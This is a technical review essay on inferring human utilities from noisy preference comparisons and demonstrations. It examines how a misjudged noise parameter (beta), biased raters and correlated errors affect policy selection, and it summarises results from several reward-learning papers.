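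More data can't always correct a bias that depends on the options' content. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) discuss a common model of human ratings, in which each score is the true utility plus a fixed bias and random noise. If the biases reverse the expected order of two options, no amount of data identifies the better one. Their own model avoids this problem by assuming that bias distorts the scale but preserves the order on average. They argue that bias shouldn't prevent people from recognising the best action in expectation. That seems plausible when people compare driving styles, but much less so when they judge a confident wrong answer to a medical question.

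Asking for comparisons instead of ratings still requires this assumption. Ji and colleagues find that comparisons give a better guarantee when the bias in ratings is extreme. When they allow equally strong bias and uncertainty in both kinds of feedback, comparisons have no provable advantage. The case for comparisons then depends on the empirical claim that people make milder errors when they compare than when they rate.

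Violations of independence are harder to notice, because correlated errors can make the majority less reliable even when p is above one half. Suppose thirty people give 20 answers each about a pair with p = 0.55, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The 600 answers then carry as much information as 125 independent ones. Collecting more answers from the same people can raise that figure towards 150 but not beyond it, and with 150 independent answers the majority is still wrong about 11% of the time. Recruiting new people would reduce the risk further.

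## Theory and tests: what follows when the assumed noise level is wrong

Most of these calculations take β as given. In practice the engineer has to choose its value, which cannot be estimated from comparisons alone because they determine only the product of β and the utility gap. If a passenger prefers steady driving to cautious driving 73% of the time, a gap of 1 with β = 1 fits the answers exactly as well as a gap of 0.2 with β = 5.

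### Anchoring β

To separate β from the utility gap, the engineer needs a known scale, and *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) shows that one known utility gap is enough to provide it. For example, the engineer could give the passenger a *calibration task*, which is to judge two drives by a printed points table that scores them 2 points apart. If the passenger picks the higher-scoring drive 90% of the time, β times the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, so β is about 1.1 per point. This β carries over to the main task only if the passenger is as consistent when judging by their own taste as when applying someone else's table.

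A convention can also fix the scale. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) treats utility as a weighted sum of several reward scores and requires the weights to add up to 1. A fit estimates each weight divided by T. If those values are 1.5 for comfort and 0.5 for speed, they add up to 2, so T is 0.5 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The options must differ in enough ways to separate the weights, and T depends on the units of the two scores.

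*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) subtracts a margin, in raw reward units, from each reward gap before dividing by an unknown scale. For three responses A, B and C, the reward gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A cancel. If the margins don't also cancel, what remains determines the scale.

Changes in β can be measured without an anchor if the utilities stay the same. In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), β varies over time, and a single unknown constant multiplies all its values. If the fitted gap between the same two drives falls from 1.0 in the first hour to 0.5 in the second, β has halved, whatever its initial value. Comparing β between two passengers in this way would require them to have the same utilities.

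### When a wrong value changes the choice

If the engineer fits utilities by maximum likelihood and picks the policy with the highest utility, any positive β leads to the same choice. Assuming a β twice the true value halves every fitted utility and leaves their order unchanged. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) allows for such rescaling in its definition of an *identifiable* preference model, which requires only that unlimited data lead to a reward function that produces equivalent behaviour.

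A wrong β does matter when another part of the calculation has a fixed scale. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses: either policy A is better than policy B by 1 unit of utility, or B is better than A by 1 unit. The engineer asks three times and gets two answers for A and one for B. The answer for B cancels one of the answers for A, and the remaining one multiplies the odds by e^β, so

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{1+e^{\beta}}$$

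This is 73% with an assumed β of 1 and 99.3% with an assumed β of 5. The engineer chooses A in both cases, but has little reason to ask again at 99.3%.

Suppose the engineer stops asking once one hypothesis reaches 95% probability. At an assumed β of 1, that hypothesis needs a lead of three answers, while at an assumed β of 5 the first answer is enough.

| True β | Assumed β | Lead required | Average number of answers | Wrong choices |
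|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5.9 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | almost none |

Underestimating β adds two questions here, while overestimating it makes more than a quarter of the choices wrong. A two-to-one split in three answers would have suggested that the assumed β was too high, since a person with β = 5 splits that way only 2% of the time. But the engineer who assumes β = 5 stops after the first answer and never sees the split.

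A wrong β can also change the choice. If earlier evidence favours B by 4 to 1, the same three answers raise the probability of A to 40% under an assumed β of 1, but to 97% under an assumed β of 5.

A wrong β causes a similar problem when the options differ in cost. Suppose steady driving is worth £1.00 a trip more to the passenger than cautious driving and uses 70p more fuel, so it is better by 30p. The passenger's true β is 0.5 per pound. An engineer who assumes β = 1 infers that steady driving is worth only 50p more to the passenger, which is less than the extra fuel cost, and chooses the cautious style. Overestimating β makes the passenger's preference look too weak here, whereas it made the evidence look too strong in the example with two hypotheses, where the size of the gap was fixed in advance.

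Language-model training often subtracts a penalty of λ times the policy's divergence from the original model from the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving λ. If noisy labels shrink the fitted rewards and β stays at 1, the trained policy stays closer to the original model. Tuning λ by trial and error can compensate for a constant error in β, but not for an error that varies across kinds of prompts.

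### Fitting β before learning the reward

The largest set of tests is in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022). In the main experiments, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal, and each of the four colours has an unknown reward. The four rewards form a vector of length 1, which fixes their scale and gives β a definite meaning.

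The person can give feedback in three ways. In a *demonstration*, they steer the agent themselves. In a *comparison*, they choose the better of two routes. In an *emergency stop*, they look at a planned route and pick the point where the agent should halt. Ghosal and colleagues model all three with the Boltzmann rule, which they apply to the possible actions at each step, the two routes, or the possible stopping times.

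Ghosal and colleagues first estimate β from a calibration phase, in which a simulated person gives feedback five times for each of four known reward functions. The person then gives feedback five times on an unknown one. The program updates a probability distribution over 1,000 candidate reward functions, averages the functions, and computes the best policy for the average. The researchers measure the selection loss on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 is a random one. They compare the fitted β with the true β and with a default of 1.

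With simulated Boltzmann feedback, the calibration phase recovered β with an average error of about 0.05, and the fitted β performed about as well as the true one. The default β did much worse when the simulated person was noisier than that value implied. When the person was more reliable, the default worked about as well as the true β for choosing a policy but gave less accurate reward estimates.

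The asymmetry arises from how the formula treats mistakes. If the person picks an option that is worse than the best by Δ, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most e^{−βΔ}. For Δ = 1, this limit is 37% at an assumed β of 1 and 0.7% at an assumed β of 5, so one mistake can almost eliminate the true reward function if the assumed β is high. At an assumed β of 0, the answers do not change the program's starting beliefs.

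Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that, for a person who never errs, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate under any assumed β. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. With the denominator included, a reward function that exaggerates the chosen option's advantage can fit the choices better than the true one. Only the simulations, then, support the claim that underestimating β does little harm.

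They then simulated demonstrations from people with systematic biases. These people were myopic, swayed by the most intense moment of a route, or too optimistic about chance events. Each chose with β = 1, but according to distorted values. Fitting β reduced the loss for the first two biases and made no difference for optimism. When the first two biases were combined at moderate strength, the loss was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases, with error margins of about 0.1. In a separate test with myopic demonstrations, lowering the default β to 0.5 brought performance closer to that of the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made performance worse.

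A lower β reduces the weight of biased feedback, but it doesn't give the program the direction of the bias. No candidate reward function reproduced the person's behaviour under extreme optimism, while many reproduced it about equally well under extreme myopia, so the true reward function couldn't be identified despite the good fit. Comparisons avoid some of these biases. For example, optimism about chance events distorts a demonstration, which takes planning, but doesn't affect a choice between two finished routes.

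When a program uses several kinds of feedback, the assumed β also affects which kind it requests. If people are equally reliable at every kind, demonstrations provide more information at high β and comparisons at low β. A person giving a demonstration can make many choices that reveal little, and a noisy person often makes one of them. A well-chosen comparison excludes those choices.

In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, and the default was 1 for all three. Using the correct β to choose questions was particularly important here because the default made comparisons seem less useful than they were. Underestimating β is therefore not always safe. In another simulation, the default of 10 was too high for every kind of feedback, and misinterpreting the answers did more harm than choosing questions poorly.

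In the user study, seven participants aged 21 to 58 were shown five reward functions on the screen, and each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, five of each kind per reward function. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the agent move six times a second and slide onwards if the participant pressed nothing. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and saw how many steps each route spent on each colour. The program fitted β on four reward functions and tested it on the fifth.

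Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a program that chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). For comparisons alone, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34), because participants answered almost perfectly. The study is small, and participants judged routes by a displayed points table rather than by their own preferences. Its results are evidence against using one β for two kinds of feedback that differ greatly in difficulty, but they give no direct evidence that fitting β helps an engineer who relies only on comparisons.

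### Small errors in the model of the person

A correct β doesn't help much if the curve from utilities to choices has the wrong shape. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much a small error in that curve can distort the reward inferred from demonstrations, rather than comparisons. Its first result is that, for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value.

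The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. In an example with a single recorded action, the person becomes a billion times more likely to choose actions in a tiny interval around it, but only if the true reward parameter is below 0.001. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such a person unlikely to exist. The construction also needs a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't apply to a choice between two options.

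Hong and colleagues' second result is more useful. It assumes that, for both the real person and the assumed model, the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c as a function of the reward parameters. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's. Roughly, the condition means that once a choice becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. A simple navigation task in the paper violates this condition.

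For a Bradley-Terry comparison, this curvature is at most β²/4, so the same small error in the model can distort utilities more when people are noisier. Suppose a persistent bias lowers the share of right answers on a close pair from 52% to 48%. The fitted utility gap shifts by 0.16 at T = 1 and by 0.32 at T = 2, which ranks the worse policy higher in both cases. The selection loss is smaller, at 0.08 and 0.16 respectively, because the two policies were close in utility.

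Hong and colleagues tested the result in grid navigation and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The simulated demonstrators underestimated randomness or inertia, cared too much about the near future, or were still learning. In every case, small errors in the assumed model came with small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation policy. These tests were fairly easy, since each had only one unknown reward parameter. They measured the error in that parameter rather than the selection loss, because in some environments a small difference in reward leads to a large difference in performance.

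### What errors reveal about strength of preference

If the passenger never made a mistake, they would always choose steady over cautious and cautious over brisk. The engineer would learn the order of the three styles but not the gaps between them. With Bradley-Terry errors at β = 1, the passenger answers correctly 73% of the time on the first pair and 77% on the second, and the engineer can use these rates to calculate gaps of 1.0 and 1.2.

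The distances between utilities matter when a policy has uncertain results. Suppose a fourth policy produces a steady drive on half of all trips and a brisk one on the other half. With utilities of 3.2, 2.2 and 1.0, it averages 2.1, so the cautious style is slightly better at 2.2. If the cautious style were worth 1.5, the mixed policy would be better, although the order of the three styles would be the same. This choice depends only on the ratio of the two gaps between adjacent utilities, so the engineer still doesn't need to know β.

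Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If people make Boltzmann errors with a known β, unlimited comparisons between arbitrary fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Unlimited error-free comparisons of the same fragments leave more reward functions possible, and they are not generally enough to find the best policy in an environment that involves chance.

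Comparisons between gambles can also give the ratio of the utility gaps, even when the person makes no errors. Skalse and colleagues consider such comparisons, for example between an even chance of a steady or a brisk drive and a cautious drive for certain. Enough of these answers fix the utility of every complete trajectory up to a shift and a change of scale, and therefore fix the ratio.

An engineer can estimate the strength of a preference precisely from a person's errors only when the error rate is moderate. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the engineer knows β. After 100 answers, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.23 at β = 1, 0.15 at β = 2.4 and 0.25 at β = 5. The estimate is most precise near β = 2.4, where the person gets about one answer in twelve wrong. At β = 10, all 100 answers will almost always agree, which shows that the gap is not small but sets no upper limit on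 it.

All this depends on knowing the form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If the passenger judges perfectly but 10% of the labels are randomly flipped, the preferred style gets 90% of the labels in every pair. An engineer who fits Bradley-Terry to steady against cautious and cautious against brisk will conclude that the cautious style lies exactly halfway between the other two, wherever it really lies. Asking about steady against brisk would expose the mistake, because Bradley-Terry predicts 98.8% for that pair and the labels would again show 90%.

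Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, find a similar benefit in demonstrations. In one example, a driver who plans well takes the same path whether they prefer high or low speed, so an observer can't infer the preference from the path. A short-sighted driver pulls out to overtake if they prefer high speed and stays in lane if they prefer low speed.

They simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect planning in 20 small random environments, with 64 candidate reward functions and a program that was given the exact form of the departure. In seven of the eight, at least one setting led to better inference than perfect planning did. The exception was a bias in how people weigh gains and losses. Boltzmann noise at β = 10, where choices are still fairly reliable, was among the three most informative kinds.

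The benefit disappears when the program uses the wrong model. Chan and colleagues report that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can produce worse beliefs than ignoring the demonstrations. Modelling the right kind of bias without knowing its exact strength still worked better than assuming noise. Ghosal and colleagues found that a noise model with a fitted β often helps with biased people. The two findings may be compatible because fitting can lower β, which moves the program back towards its starting beliefs and so limits the damage from a wrong model.

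### A separate β for each item

One β for a whole dataset treats every answer as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving each label its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as rating "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". The label's β is then

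$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. Horter and colleagues choose both on validation data with known correct answers.

Horter and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions about 8 biases, and the part of CogBias that they used has about 29,000 questions about 29 biases. They simulated biased annotators rather than using human labels, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained reward models on these labels and then trained a language model, Mistral-7B, against each reward model.

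On CogBias, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training. Training with β = 1 for every label lowered its accuracy to 1.8%, and other fixed values and random ones gave similar results. Training with a separate β for each label raised accuracy to 67.6%, with 82.7% when half the labels were biased and 53.5% when five in six were. On BRU, accuracy was 49.2% with a separate β for each label and about 10% with a fixed β. The 49.2% was 8.3 percentage points above the untrained model's accuracy, but with only 21 test questions this difference was not statistically significant.

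For a single pair with three biased labels and one correct one, the fitted reward favours the correct answer only if the correct label's β is more than three times that of a biased label. A fixed β fails because the fitted reward then follows the majority of labels, and random values don't systematically favour either side. The method works because the judge provides information about which answer is biased. On CogBias, accuracy improved by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed β for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time. For the four kinds on which the judge was close to guessing, accuracy improved by at most 1 point.

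Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's estimates and recalculated β without retraining the models. Even when this lowered the judge's accuracy from 83% to 57%, the changes in β favoured the correct labels on average. The main comparisons don't include a model trained directly on the judge's own choices, so it's unclear how much the simulated human labels contributed.

The method uses β to weight labels, not to model how people err. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities of choosing each of the two answers add up to 1, which requires the same β for both. Here β depends on which answer the person chose. With a utility gap of 1, a β of 0.9 for the better answer and a β of 0.1 for the worse one, the probabilities are 71% and 48%, which add up to 119%. The formula also keeps β above zero, so a label that is almost certainly biased still counts slightly in favour of the biased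 answer. If every label on a pair is biased, the reward model still learns the bias, but more slowly.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead varies β by feature and tries to make people's answers fit that assumption by telling them which features to focus on. The robot first infers which features a person neglected in earlier demonstrations, such as how close a mug of coffee came to someone. It then asks the person to focus on those features when comparing two movements, and sets β to zero for all the others.

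In a study with 12 participants, each answering ten questions per task, these instructions significantly improved the inferred reward. Discarding the robot's earlier beliefs about the neglected features also helped, and the two changes worked better together. But answers about one feature don't show how to weigh it against the rest. In simulations with one neglected feature, the chosen movements improved over the first few questions and then became worse. One participant in the study wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the other factors.

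## Simulations in which a user chooses among candidate policies

When an experimenter specifies a simulated user's utilities, they can run a method with that user answering its queries, see which policy is selected, and calculate the selection loss exactly. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with policies in the form of *decision trees*. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests (is the pole leaning to the right?) that ends in an action (push the cart right). People can read such a policy, and may care about its shape as well as its results. A doctor, for example, might accept a slightly less accurate tree if it is short enough to check. The paper's method, PASTEL, learns which trade-offs a user wants and evolves new trees to match.

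### How PASTEL works

PASTEL describes each tree by four numbers: the reward it earns, its depth, its number of end points (*leaves*), and a 0 or 1 for whether it uses a particular input or action. The user's utility is a weighted sum of these numbers, and their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Since each question is about whole policies, a lucky trajectory can affect the answer only through a tree's estimated reward.

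The method has five steps:

1. *Starting trees.* PASTEL trains an expert policy by reinforcement learning, then trains trees of various maximum depths to imitate it.
2. *Filtering.* It drops a tree if another is at least as good on all four numbers and better on one. The remaining trees form the *Pareto frontier*.
3. *Question.* PASTEL keeps three estimates of the user's weights. For every pair of remaining trees, it calculates where each estimate would move after either answer, and asks about the pair for which the two results differ most in direction.
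4. *Update.* The answer shifts all three estimates.
5. *New trees.* For each estimate, an *evolutionary algorithm* swaps branches between trees, alters or removes others, and favours trees that score well under that estimate.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the questions run out, and the three estimates then vote on the final tree. The update in step 4 is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(o - p)\,(f_A - f_B)$$

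where w is an estimate of the weights, f_A and f_B are the descriptions of the two trees, o is 1 if the user chose tree A and 0 if not, p is the probability that the estimate gave to A, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose p is 0.75. An answer for A moves the weights in A's favour by 0.25 units, and an answer for B moves them back by 0.75. If the user picks A three times out of four, these moves cancel and the estimate stays where it is on average. A single wrong answer is therefore a setback that later answers can reverse.

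The update leaves out β, which would change only the scale of the estimated weights and not which tree scores highest.

Filtering avoids questions with predictable answers, but it leaves the user with harder ones. When one tree is better on every measure, its advantages add up, whereas between two trees on the frontier, a disadvantage in depth partly cancels an advantage in reward. Frontier trees therefore tend to be closer in utility, and a Bradley-Terry user makes more mistakes when comparing them.

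### Results after 20 or 40 questions

Milani and colleagues used two tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and in PotholeWorld it changes lanes to avoid potholes. Each simulated user had four weights, which varied in steps of a quarter and had absolute values adding up to 1. This gives 35 users per task, and each was simulated three times with different random seeds. Users answered 20 questions in CartPole and 40 in PotholeWorld, with β = 10.

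The score runs from 0 for the worst tree found to 1 for the best. The researchers found both trees by running the evolutionary algorithm with the user's true weights. The selection loss, as a share of the range between these two trees, is 1 minus the score.

PASTEL scored higher than both rival methods, VIPER and RDPS (*randomized dueling preference selection*), in both tasks. VIPER trains trees to imitate an expert and picks the one with the highest reward, regardless of what the user wants. RDPS uses a winner-stays rule, so one wrong answer can replace the best tree. In PotholeWorld, RDPS began with good trees but improved little on them with further questions. This fits the theory, in which more answers soon add almost nothing under a winner-stays rule.

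The comparison with RDPS isn't quite even, because RDPS has no step that creates new trees. Milani and colleagues measured the value of each part of PASTEL by removing it:

| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| No new trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All questions first, then new trees | 0.716 | 0.986 |
| No Pareto filter | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Random questions | 0.971 | 0.988 |

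The standard errors are 0.02 or less, except for the score of 0.716, which has a standard error of 0.047. Choosing questions carefully made almost no difference, and the filter helped a little. Milani and colleagues conclude that creating new trees matters most. That is true in CartPole, but in PotholeWorld the timing of the questions mattered more.

The versions in the second and third rows both ask only about the starting trees, so their estimates of the user's weights should be about equally good. In PotholeWorld, the version that then picks a starting tree scores 0.935, while the one that breeds new trees for those estimates scores only 0.716. Milani and colleagues explain that few of the starting trees there are good, so the method learned little from its questions about the trade-offs that matter among better trees. The rough estimate was good enough for choosing from a short list,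 but a wide search found trees that scored well under the estimate because it was wrong. The full method avoids this by asking about the new trees as it creates them.

This is the same danger as overoptimising a reward model, here one with only four weights. So a given amount of noise in the answers can also cause very different losses, depending on how many policies the method can reach.

### A noise test whose labels contradict its formula

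Milani and colleagues varied the noise only in CartPole, setting β to 10, 30 and 50. Their formula multiplies the utility gap by β, so answers become more reliable as β grows. For a gap of 0.1, the user picks the better tree 73% of the time at β = 10, 95% at β = 30 and 99.3% at β = 50. Their description of the settings agrees with the formula, because it associates larger values with a greater disparity in probability between the best and worst starting trees. But they label the three settings easy, medium and hard, which suggests that answers become noisier as β grows.

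The labels may simply be in the wrong order, or the program may have divided by β, which would make β a temperature. Dividing by β is hard to believe if utilities run from 0 to 1, because even the largest possible gap would then give the right answer only 52.5% of the time at the easy setting, and PASTEL could hardly have scored 0.987 after 20 such answers. It is plausible if the program used raw numbers, with rewards of up to 500. A utility gap of 25 would then not be unusual, and the user would be right 92%, 70% and 62% of the time at the three settings. The paper doesn't state the scale or link to code that could settle the question.

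PASTEL found better trees than RDPS at all three settings, and its results varied less, so this ranking holds whichever setting was the noisiest. But how far the result extends to unreliable users depends on which setting that was. If the formula is right, the main results at β = 10 already come from the noisiest users in the study, and the test didn't cover less reliable ones. If the labels are right, the main results come from the least noisy setting, and the test adds two noisier ones.

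Part of PASTEL's lead comes from breeding new trees, which raised its CartPole score from 0.887 to 0.987, rather than from robustness to noise. A fairer test of robustness would compare RDPS with the version of PASTEL that breeds no new trees, at each noise level.

### Treating every answer as true

A method that discards every set of weights inconsistent with an answer can lose the true weights after one wrong answer. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei et al., 2024) measured how often this leads to a wrong choice. Simulated users chose among 1,000 options, each a random vector of values for several criteria, such as a house's rent, location and number of bedrooms. The options weren't policies, but the task is the same as choosing among trees that PASTEL has reduced to four numbers. The answers had a fixed flip rate η and no other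 errors.

The paper's own method starts with several thousand random sets of weights and counts how many of the user's answers each set contradicts. It keeps the sets whose count is at most two above the lowest, then queries the user about options that different remaining sets rank first. It stops when all the remaining sets rank the same option first. The method doesn't require a value for η.

If a wrong set of weights disagrees with the true one on K of the questions asked so far, each correct answer to those questions contradicts the wrong set and each mistake contradicts the true one. The wrong set therefore has K(1 − 2η) more contradictions on average, with a standard deviation of 2√(Kη(1 − η)). With η = 0.1 and K = 10, the difference averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1.9, so a wrong set will rarely stay within two contradictions of the true one.

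The table compares this method with a standard one that treats answers as hard constraints and asks questions to reduce the largest possible regret. The flip rate is 10%, and each row gives averages over 100 simulated users. The third column is the probability that a user gets that many answers right in a row.

| Criteria | Hard constraints: questions | Chance of no mistake | Hard constraints: best option found | Counting contradictions: questions | Counting contradictions: best option found |
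|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 62% | 60% | 10.7 | 100% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 44% | 34% | 22.2 | 100% |
| 5 | 11.9 | 28% | 34% | 30.4 | 97% |
| 6 | 16.7 | 17% | 28% | 35.9 | 100% |

With hard constraints, the method finds the best policy about as often as the user makes no mistakes. Counting contradictions takes two to three times as many questions but almost always finds it. This is still far fewer questions than the 999 comparisons in a knockout tournament, because the answers only have to determine a few weights.

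Escamocher and colleagues also varied the flip rate, η, with four criteria and 10,000 sets of weights. The method found the best option every time up to η = 0.15, then 94% of the time at 0.20 and 88% at 0.25. When answers are noisier, they suggest keeping weights with more than two extra contradictions, which would make the method ask more questions before it stops. A Bayesian method was about as accurate at η = 0.1, but took several seconds to choose each question instead of a few hundredths of a second. These figures don't measure selection loss, which could be very small even at a 12% failure rate, because the second best of 1,000 options may be nearly as good as the best.

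*Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar collapse with Boltzmann errors. The simulated robot sets a table, and users differ in three preferences: whether the cupboards and drawers end up open or closed, how many of them the robot uses, and the order of the jobs. Each user answers ten questions, each about two complete runs. One program picks at random among the combinations of preferences that agree with all ten answers. The other is a neural network that learns from many simulated users to predict preferences from answers.

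This table gives the share of users for whom each program identified all three preferences:

| Noise in the user's answers | Agrees with every answer | Network trained without noise | Network trained at β = 10 | Network trained at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% | 68% | 17% |
| β = 10 | 53% | 63% | 65% | 17% |
| β = 1 | 7% | 17% | 22% | 13% |
| β = 0.5 | 6% | 13% | 17% | 12% |

The program that treats every answer as correct is the best of the four without noise, but at all three noisy settings it does worse than the networks trained without noise or at β = 10. Training with a little noise makes the network more tolerant of mistakes but slightly worse when there are none. In the last column, where users have β = 1, the network trained at β = 1 does worse than the one trained at β = 10, even though it should be the best for those users. Such noisy examples were probably too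 hard to learn from.

At β = 1, which Narcomey and colleagues call a typical noise level, even the best network misses at least one preference for 78% of users. As before, this percentage doesn't measure selection loss, since a user may lose little utility when the robot does the jobs in the wrong order but leaves the cupboards as the user likes them.

### When a low opinion of the user causes more mistakes

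The user's error rate is an input in these simulations, but under Boltzmann noise it also depends on which questions the system asks. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) reports this in a system that models the user's competence. In each round the system demonstrates one new behaviour, and the user says whether it is better than the best so far. The system then updates its estimate of the user's utility, which it again models as a weighted sum of features.

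Their model of errors has a threshold. If the utility gap is above it, the user is always right. Below it, the chance of a mistake rises in a straight line to one half at a gap of zero. The system doesn't know the threshold, and treats every value from 0 to a maximum M as equally likely, with a fresh value for each answer. (With a fixed threshold, one unusually large mistake could lead it permanently astray.) For a gap Δ no larger than M, averaging over the thresholds gives a pair error of

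$$\varepsilon = \frac12 - \frac{\Delta}{2M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{\Delta}\right)$$

At a gap of 0.25, this is 20% for M = 1, 8% for M = 0.5 and zero for M = 0.25. A larger M therefore means a less competent user.

Akrour and colleagues varied the simulated user's M and the system's assumed M independently, in a grid of 25 squares where an agent has to learn which squares the user values. They ran each combination 21 times. The utility of the resulting policy depended mainly on the user's real competence, and less on the competence the system assumed. The user also made more mistakes when the system underestimated their competence, whatever their real competence was. A system that assumes the answers are unreliable learns slowly and keeps demonstrating poor behaviours, which are hard to compare because they differ little in utility. If the user is competent and the system assumes so, it soon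 demonstrates behaviours that are easier to tell apart.

This qualifies the earlier calculation, in which underestimating β added only two questions. That calculation used the same pair throughout, so the user's accuracy couldn't change. When the questions depend on what the system has learned, underestimating β can make the user's answers less accurate.

Overestimating the user's accuracy may be even more dangerous, but the experiments didn't test this because the assumed M was never below the real one. The system assigns zero probability to a mistake when the gap exceeds its assumed M, so the formula suggests that a single such mistake would eliminate the true utilities, as it does with hard constraints.

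The system needed about 30 answers to reach the target behaviour in the grid. In a version of the cart-and-pole task, it needed two on average, regardless of M. In a bicycle-riding task, it needed 15 at M = 1, and performance declined gradually as noise increased. Akrour and colleagues call M = 1 the low-noise setting for the bicycle, although it is the noisiest of the three settings in the grid. This may not be an error like the one in the PASTEL labels, because M is measured in units of utility, so the same M produces fewer mistakes in a task where behaviours differ more in utility.

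*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) is a theoretical study in which the user also has a threshold, but answers "indistinguishable" instead of guessing when the difference between two policies falls below it. The number of questions then grows only with the logarithm of the precision, whereas it grows with the square of the precision for a majority vote under Bradley-Terry errors. Letting people decline close comparisons could therefore greatly reduce the number of questions, provided they know when they can't tell the policies apart.

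### Uncertain users and uncertain policies

Selection can also go wrong if the engineer measures the policies badly. In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) simulated measurement noise and mistaken answers together. Each trial of a policy returns a noisy score on each of two objectives, and the method has separate budgets for trials and questions. It allows for a 5% chance that an answer is mistaken, so an answer that contradicts a set of weights makes that set less likely but doesn't rule it out.

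On 10,000 random problems, a method that spread its questions evenly among the trials found the best policy 75.1% of the time. Asking all the questions at the start gave 72.7%, and asking them all at the end gave 67.8%, because the method had already used trials on policies that this user would never choose. When the method knew the user's utilities from the start, it found the best policy 83.3% of the time, so about 17% of its choices were wrong even with perfect knowledge of the user. Having to learn the user's weights added about 8 percentage points of error when the questions were spread evenly. In this simulation, more trials might have helped more than better answers.

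Reymond and colleagues then had the method plan ahead by simulating many possible sequences of trials and questions before each step. On 30 problems, this raised the share of correct choices from 74.5% to 78.4%, compared with 85.3% when the utilities were known. They didn't vary the 5% allowance for mistakes, so the study doesn't show how noisier answers would change these figures.

### Users who fit the learner's model

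In all of these simulations that learn weights, the user's utility is a weighted sum of the features given to the learner. PASTEL's users also make exactly the kind of errors that its update assumes. The other studies relax some of these assumptions. Escamocher and colleagues' method isn't given the flip rate, Narcomey and colleagues test networks on noise that they weren't trained for, and Akrour and colleagues allow the system's estimate of the user's competence to be wrong. But none of them includes a user who cares about something missing from the feature list. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that their users have fixed, linear preferences, and that synthetic answers may not reflect the diversity of real people.

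Suppose a user of PASTEL wants the cart to move smoothly, which none of the four numbers measures. If the shallow starting trees happen to move it more smoothly, the user will tend to choose them, and PASTEL will infer that the user prefers shallow trees. This does little harm while the user is choosing among the starting trees. But the evolutionary algorithm can then produce a very shallow tree that jerks the cart back and forth, and give it a high score. More answers about the starting trees would only strengthen the mistaken inference. Answers about the new trees might reveal the mistake, but PASTEL has no weight for smoothness and could only adjust the weights on the four numbers.

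Escamocher and colleagues' calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a user consistently misreads one criterion, such as taking the yearly cost of a flat for its monthly rent, their answers contradict the true weights on every question decided by that criterion. A set of weights that reproduces the misreading then has the fewest contradictions, and the method stops with confidence at the wrong option.

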